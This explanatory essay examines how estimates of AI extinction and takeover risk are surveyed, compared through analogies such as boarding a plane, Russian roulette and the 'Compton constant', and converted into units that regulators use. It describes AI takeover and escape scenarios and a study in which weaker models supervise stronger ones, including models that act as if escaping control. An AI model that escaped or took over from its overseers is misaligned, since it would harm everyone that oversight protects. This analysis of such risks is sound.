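Respondents also treated the size of the risk and what to do about it as separate questions. Although 63% saw at least a moderate risk, 48% agreed with pausing the development of more advanced AI and 31% wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports on another poll, in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

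Other polls ask whether people are worried. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals with that concern has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Such polls show who is worried and how that changes, but not how likely respondents think the outcome is, since a concerned person might put the risk at 1% or at 90%.

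Expert panels don't always ask about extinction either. For its 2025 report on global risks, the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,300 experts from universities, business, government and other organizations. About 12% expected "global catastrophic risks" from technology within ten years. That category covers more than AI, and the report never mentions human extinction, so the 12% shouldn't be read as a higher estimate of the same danger as the tournament's 3%.

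### What a survey median can support

A survey median describes the opinions of the people who answered. An accurate public statement of AI Impacts' 2023 result would be: "About one in seven of the researchers invited took part. Half of the participants asked put the chance that AI ever causes human extinction, or a similarly severe loss of human power, at 5% or more."

Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero, about 7% of everyone invited would still put it at 5% or more, so the concern isn't confined to a handful of people. But the survey can't show that half of all AI researchers hold this view, because the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

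Medians are also useful for comparing groups that answered the same question in the same format at about the same time. The tournament provides good evidence that its AI experts were more worried than its superforecasters, whatever the true probability is. Repeating a question word for word can show whether a group's opinion is changing, as long as similar people keep answering.

Using a median as an estimate of the risk itself is much harder to defend. Karger suggests that decision-makers try both the superforecasters' figure, roughly 0.3%, and the experts' figure, roughly 3%. If the best policy is the same under both, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision; otherwise, the decision-maker should be less confident. Applying this test to the graduates' answers would mean trying figures from 2% down to 1 in 30 million, and only very cheap precautions would look worthwhile across that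 range.

A speaker who quotes a median also has to state the period it covers. AI Impacts' 5% has no end date, so nobody can convert it into a yearly risk or compare it with Hubinger's 10% for one decade. A researcher who expected all the danger to come more than 50 years later could have given the same 5% as one who expected all of it before 2030.

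## How AI risk estimates are put to the public and to governments

Few people read the surveys and forecasts behind AI risk figures. Most get the numbers from talks, interviews, open letters and headlines, often with a comparison. The comparison also gives them a reference class for AI, such as flights, games of chance or physics experiments.

### Boarding a plane

The best-known comparison is to boarding a plane, which Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, popularized in 2023. In their talk *The AI Dilemma* (transcribed by The Singju Post), they cited the 10% from AI Impacts' 2022 survey and asked who would board a plane if half its engineers gave a 10% chance that everyone on it would die in a crash. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) put the same question to readers of *The New York Times* in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*.

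The flight comparison correctly presents the risk as a single trial in which everyone survives or dies together, which a risk per person or per year does not show. It also makes clear that the warning comes from people who build the technology.

Comparing AI risk to a plane that engineers give a 10% chance of crashing puts a judgment alongside a rate counted from past flights. People know how safe flying is because airlines have flown hundreds of millions of flights, and fewer than one in a million ends in a fatal crash. An aircraft engineer who gave a 10% chance of a crash would have to know of a terrible fault in that particular plane. The AI researchers had no accident record and no finished machine to inspect.

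Retellings made the judgment look firmer. Harari and colleagues mentioned over 700 researchers, but Sundin points out in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that only 162 of them answered the question that produced the 10%. Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* (2023) said Harris and Raskin "spoke to" the researchers, as though the two had run the survey themselves.

Sundin also objects that the plane in the analogy does not exist. Nobody knew how to build superintelligent AI, Sundin argues, so asking researchers about its dangers was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2023, since some forecasters expect such systems within a year or two, but engineers still have not been able to test one.

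The comparison also makes refusing seem to have no downside. When Raskin put it to the television interviewer Lester Holt, Holt answered "Leave me at the gate!", according to the transcript in *Video Link*. A passenger who stays at the gate misses a trip, but a world that gave up advanced AI would lose whatever cures and wealth it might have brought, and would still face other dangers. Sundin notes that 559 people in the same survey also rated good outcomes. On average, they gave a 24% chance that machines better than people at every task would turn out extremely well for humanity, and a 14% chance that they would turn out extremely badly.

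Harari and colleagues accept that AI could help defeat cancer, but argue that the height of a skyscraper of benefits doesn't matter if its foundation collapses. They also ask to slow down to whatever speed "enables us to get this right", so they are proposing to delay the flight, not cancel it. A delay gives up less than a refusal would, but it is worth having only if the engineers use the time to make the plane safer, and the 10% estimate doesn't show whether they could.

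The comparison to boarding a plane is too mild in one respect, because refusing to fly protects a person from a plane crash, but refusing to use AI would not protect anyone from a catastrophe that killed everyone.

The Axios version from September 2026, in which Boeing's head of safety warns about the *next* generation of aircraft, fits Hubinger's worry about future systems better. A passenger who listened closely could board today's flight and still object to the next design. But the imagined warning comes just before takeoff, so many readers will probably picture their own plane crashing.

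### Russian roulette

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, the same as the chance of losing one round of Russian roulette. Lofthouse (2020), in *WE'RE ALL PLAYING RUSSIAN ROULETTE*, recalls that the cosmologist Martin Rees pointed out those odds in 2003 and called the gamble "blazingly foolish".

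Russian roulette conveys that the danger is self-inflicted and that a loss is final. Unlike the plane comparison, it also matches the probability it illustrates. But Ord's 1 in 6 covers all causes over a century, and he gave 1 in 10 for AI alone. The outcome he estimated also includes a collapse from which civilization never recovers, which some people could survive. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), by the statistician Steven Stern, describes this outcome correctly in its text, but its headline mentions only extinction.

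Comparing estimates of different outcomes caused confusion even in a friendly interview. Rees had given civilization a 1 in 2 chance of collapse, which sounds far gloomier than Ord's estimate. Ord explained that Rees was including collapses from which people might recover, and that Rees would probably put extinction below 1 in 6. Lofthouse concluded that Ord thinks the risk has grown since 2003. That doesn't follow, because two people can disagree about a risk that has stayed the same.

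A revolver with one bullet in six chambers has exactly known odds, but Ord meant his numbers to be right only to within an order of magnitude, so his 1 in 6 could mean anything from about 5% to 50%. Stern doubts that the values are accurate and suspects that 1 in 6 succeeded for psychological reasons, since 1 in 100 is easy to ignore and 1 in 3 sounds like raving. For asteroids, where there is evidence to count, he cites an estimate of 1 in 300 million for the century, compared with Ord's 1 in a million. Stern does see some use in the numbers as a ranking, with AI above engineered pandemics (1 in 30) and both far above climate change (1 in 1,000). Ord told Lofthouse that he hoped some ordinary human bias was misleading him, but that few critics had dealt with the evidence against that.

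People who hear the risk compared to Russian roulette can also misjudge how many times humanity faces it. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarizes Ord as holding that humanity "cannot carry on playing". If every century carried a 1 in 6 risk, the chance of surviving five centuries would be about 40%. But Ord hopes that humanity will end this dangerous period by becoming wiser, in which case the risk would not return each century.

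Ord estimates a 1 in 6 risk of existential catastrophe this century, including a 1 in 10 risk from AI. If the AI risk is independent of the other dangers, those dangers together carry a risk of about 7%. A world without AI would still face that 7%, though AI might have raised or lowered it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses Russian roulette to make a different point, about consent. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, quotes him as saying that governments are letting private companies play it "with every human being on earth". In the usual game, players risk only their own lives. Russell blames governments because he believes that every chief executive would like to stop but can't do so alone. The comparison implies odds of 1 in 6 whether he intends it to or not, but this does little harm here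 because the estimates he usually cites run from 10% to 25%.

### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, prefers a comparison with the first atomic bomb test. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark wrote with three of his students, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. The name refers to Arthur Compton's supposed limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

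This puts AI among experiments that nobody may run until someone has calculated the danger. It rightly makes the builders responsible for that calculation, and it reflects the fact that the risk is taken once, on everyone's behalf. In the Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark says it isn't enough for companies to "feel good about it". He hopes that a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for international safety rules.

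However, the physicists had laws of nature to calculate with. Engels and colleagues had AI models play four games in which a weaker model tries to supervise a stronger one, for example by spotting a hidden flaw in computer code. They measured how performance changed with general ability, and extrapolated. When the stronger model is 400 points ahead on a chess-style rating, supervision succeeds 9.4% to 51.7% of the time, depending on the game. They acknowledge that the games are much simpler than real supervision and that a model told to act as if it were escaping may behave differently from one that is really trying to escape.

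The Guardian reported that Tegmark had found a 90% probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. That number may come from two of the four games, which have failure rates of about 90%, but the rate in another is 48%. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* went further and looked forward to knowing "the exact percentage chance it has of ending us all". Losing control of AI and dying from it are separate outcomes, and neither has an exact percentage. Even Compton's own number is reported inconsistently, as three in a million in the original interview, one in three million in The Guardian and three in 100,000 in the paper.

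The Compton constant is a per-event risk, covering one attempt to keep control of a more capable system. Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if such attempts recur. If p is the chance of failure each time and an attempt takes place every τ years, the chance of still being in control after t years is

(1 − p)^(t/τ)

If the Compton constant, the chance of losing control on each attempt, is 10% and there is one attempt a year, the chance of keeping control for ten years is 35%, and the chance of having lost it reaches 50% after about six and a half years. With a constant of 1%, reaching 50% takes 69 years. A company that published its Compton constant would therefore also have to say how often it planned to take the risk.

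### Beside pandemics and nuclear war

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that gave no numbers. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

This class is a better match in scale than smoking or driving. It also shows governments that the signatories want AI risk to get the kind of attention given to defense and public health. But the three dangers differ in ways the sentence leaves out. Pandemics have happened many times, and nuclear weapons have killed people in war, whereas extinction by AI has no precedent. Pandemics recur, while the danger from AI may come mostly from one transition. The sentence also compares extinction by AI with pandemics of any size, nearly all of which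 fall far short of extinction. Readers could easily assume that the signatories thought the three equally likely.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that AI extinction does not belong among the risks treated as global priorities. They argue that making it one would take money, lawmaking and attention from other problems, such as surveillance, disinformation or the loss of workers' jobs. They compare the case for it to Pascal's wager, in which an infinitely bad outcome outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. They note that societies spend little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is improbable. They also expect plenty of warning, because an AI could do without people only once mines, factories and power plants were fully automated.

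A supporter can reply that the wager doesn't apply to someone who puts the risk at 10%, because a risk that large is worrying even without infinite stakes. Richards and colleagues call extinction "extremely unlikely", and the central disagreement is whether they are right. The statement gives no probability, which helped people with very different estimates to sign it but left critics and signatories with no figure to argue about.

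### A percentage by itself

The simplest way to present an estimate is to give the number alone, often without a time period. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) lists a 25% chance of catastrophic harm from Dario Amodei, 20% from Elon Musk and 10% from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, with no period for any of them. Amodei's figure may be higher than Pichai's because he is more worried, or only because he is considering a longer period.

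Hubinger did give a time period, but his estimate still changed as it spread. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) repeated a BBC report of a more than 10% chance that AI "could" kill everyone within a decade. In Hubinger's post, the "could" is in a different sentence from the estimate. Taken literally, the combined version gives the chance that AI becomes *able* to kill everyone, which is a weaker claim than giving the same chance that it does. A short report can avoid such changes. TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, a two-paragraph Chinese news item, kept the "more than", the decade and the fact that the estimate was personal.

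People who defend plain percentages can argue that each comparison above still needed a percentage and added associations the speaker could not control.

### Forecasts from autumn 2026

In a series of lectures in Toronto two months after Hubinger's post, Paul Christiano said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and running things on Earth as people do today, with anyone who tried to stop them as powerless as one person against the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He gave more figures in an interview a week later, which Patel (2026) published in full in *Paul Christiano*.

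In the same month, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its predictions forward in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

| Speaker | Outcome | Period | Condition | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated | More than 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Three years | None stated | "High" |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Three years | Development continues as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
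| Christiano | AI takeover | One year | None stated | More like 10% than 1% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | One year | Full speed, without precautions that slow it much | Significantly more than 10% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | One year | No slowdown | About 1 in 3 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | By the end of 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely |
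| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | By the end of 2027 | The same | 35–65% |

Hubinger's 10% and Christiano's 10% can't be compared, because one covers ten years and the other covers one year. Christiano's definition of takeover also doesn't require any deaths, although he thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die in one. Hubinger and Christiano might still agree completely. For example, if one takeover in five killed everyone, a 50% chance of takeover would mean a 10% chance of extinction.

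Christiano's own figures don't form a single series either. A reader who saw 10% for one year and 50% for three might work out that 50% over three years averages about 21% a year, and conclude that he expects the danger to double. But the 50% assumes full speed, while the 10% allows for the chance that developers slow down. At full speed his one-year figure is "significantly more" than 10%, which could well be 21%. (He did say that much of the risk lies more than a year away, but these numbers don't show it.)

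The most comparable forecasts are Christiano's 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence and the 35–65% from Lifland and colleagues. Their outcomes are similar, their periods differ by less than two months, and both assume no slowdown. Both are probabilities of a capability, so a reader needs a second probability to estimate the risk of harm, and can tentatively derive one from Christiano's figures. If takeover requires superintelligence, a more than 10% chance of takeover and a 33% chance of superintelligence imply that at least three in ten cases of superintelligence lead to takeover within the year.

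Older figures cause further confusion. According to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, Christiano in 2023 gave a 20% chance that most humans die, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future, within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. The ten years start when that AI is built, not on a fixed date. The 46% is close to his recent estimate of about 50%, but the two figures measure different things, so their closeness is not evidence that his views have stayed the same.

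Reporters usually repeated the number but left out its context. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quoted the "high risk" without the coin-flip comparison that quantifies it. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) included a condition, but changed it from the speed of development to whether AI laboratories "take proactive steps". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, explained that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, though the headline gives his position on the board. The headline's "next year" could also mean the calendar year 2027 instead of the coming twelve months. The phrase "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" is a rough statement of magnitude that someone who believed the risk was 5% could make.

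The subtitle of Wells's article made the strongest claim, that AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano had told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. A cause with a 30% probability can be the most likely one if every other cause is less likely.

### The periods and limits that governments use

Officials already compare dangers using methods that require particular units. Since 2023, Britain's National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies to prepare for, has rated the likelihood of a reasonable worst case within five years for accidents and natural hazards, and within two years for deliberate attacks. The ratings fall into five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%.

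If a 10% risk over ten years is spread evenly, it is about 5.1% over five years, which would put an AI catastrophe in the register's second-highest likelihood band if it counted as an accident. It is about 2.1% over two years, which would put it in the middle band if it counted as an attack. An AI system that escapes control is not clearly either. If the risk is not spread evenly, the five-year figure could be anywhere from zero, if the danger all falls in the second half of the decade, to the full 10%, if it all falls in the first. The register's highest category for deaths begins at just over 1,000, so extinction would fall in the same category as a very bad industrial accident. The 2023 edition put AI among "chronic" risks, which it did not score in this way.

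Safety regulators mostly set limits per year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of death as the most a worker should normally face, and 1 in 10,000 as the most an industry should impose on a member of the public. Below those limits, companies must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For a single major industrial site, its guideline is that an accident killing 50 or more people should be less likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. Hubinger's figure averages about 1.05% a year, which is more than 100 times the limit for the public and more than 50 times the guideline for a large accident.

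Engels and colleagues cite American limits of 1 in 10,000 per year for reactor core damage and 1 in 100,000 per hour for aircraft fatalities. The aircraft limit resembles the target for small private planes, while the standard for airliners is far stricter, at about one catastrophic failure of a given kind per billion flight hours. Comparing AI risk with the looser limit shows how much the unit matters. Ten years contain about 88,000 hours, so a 10% risk from AI over a decade is about 1.2 in a million per hour, or roughly an eighth of that limit. The comparison fails because people spend only a few hours a year in small planes, whereas the risk from AI would be continuous, and because a crash kills only the people on board and perhaps a few on the ground.

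Russell argues in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI* that if society accepts a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, it should accept a yearly chance of extinction of at most 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion, which makes AI "100,000 to a million times too dangerous". He gave PC Gamer the same limit of about 1 in 100 million a year and compared it with estimates from AI executives that specify no time period. His multiples correspond to an AI risk of about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. If the 10% risk applied to a decade instead, the multiples would be ten times larger.

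Russell's starting point is also 1,000 times stricter than the core-damage limit that Engels and colleagues cite. Starting from their limit, the same reasoning would allow a 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million yearly chance of extinction. Estimates like Hubinger's would still exceed that by a factor of at least 1,000, so his conclusion would hold, but with smaller multiples. A yearly limit is also poorly suited to a transition that happens once. It would have to become a total, such as 1 in a million for the whole transition, which is what 1 in 100 million a year adds up to over a century. Someone would also have to decide whether each company gets the whole allowance or all of them share it.

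Laws on advanced AI define the severity of a catastrophe more clearly than its likelihood. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in certain ways, such as through a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society from the most capable general-purpose models, and gives no number of deaths. Under the accompanying code of practice, companies define their own levels of unacceptable risk by what a model can do, and may add probability estimates.

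Extinction exceeds California's threshold by a factor of 160 million. Yet Hubinger's 10% would not help an official to apply the law, because it covers every company and every future system, while the law concerns particular developers and their models. To use an estimate like his, an official would need to have it in these units:

- **Harm:** the number of deaths or the amount of damage, in place of "doom" or "catastrophe".
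- **Time:** the chance within the one, two or five years that the official's own rules use, counted from a stated date, together with the total if the risk is taken only once.
- **Scope:** whether the figure is for one model, one company or the whole world.
- **Policy:** what the estimate assumes that governments and companies will do, and what it would be if they did something else.

Officials are most likely to lack an estimate of the risk if governments intervene. Christiano's estimate of roughly even odds assumes that AI development proceeds at full speed, and he hopes the true risk is lower because governments will intervene. He called the risk "exceptionally high" even with intervention but gave no number, so a minister could not work out how much intervention would reduce it.

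### One estimate in six forms

The table below restates a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years of September 2026. Hubinger's estimate was "more than" 10%, so each figure is a minimum. The two-step version uses the invented split from earlier.

| Form | Wording | What it adds | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated chance | "A 10% chance that AI kills everyone by September 2036, and a 90% chance that it doesn't" | The outcome, the deadline and the fact that it happens to everyone or no one | When in the decade the danger falls, and what remains afterward |
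| Yearly average | "About 1% a year for ten years" | A figure to set beside yearly safety limits | That most of the danger may fall in one or two years |
| Risk-register period | "About 5% in the next five years" | A place in the 5–25% band | The assumption that the risk is spread evenly |
| Per person | "A 10% chance for each person alive, or 800 million deaths on average" | A figure to set beside personal risks, or to use in weighing costs and benefits | That everyone would die together, and that later generations would never be born |
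| Imagined futures | "In 10 of 100 ways the decade could go, AI kills everyone" | What the percentage is a percentage of | That nobody has counted any futures |
| Two steps | "An 80% chance of a transition to far more capable AI this decade, and a 12.5% chance that it kills everyone if it happens" | Which step a policy would change, and how much risk is left later | Nothing about the steps, but only the forecaster can supply the two numbers |

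Two forecasters could agree on every row except the last. Suppose one is certain the transition will come this decade and gives it a 10% chance of killing everyone. The other gives the transition a 20% chance of coming this decade and a 50% chance of killing everyone whenever it comes. Both would tell a reporter "10% within ten years". If the decade passed safely, the first would consider the danger over, while the second would think the transition was 89% likely to be still ahead and would put the remaining risk as high as 44%.
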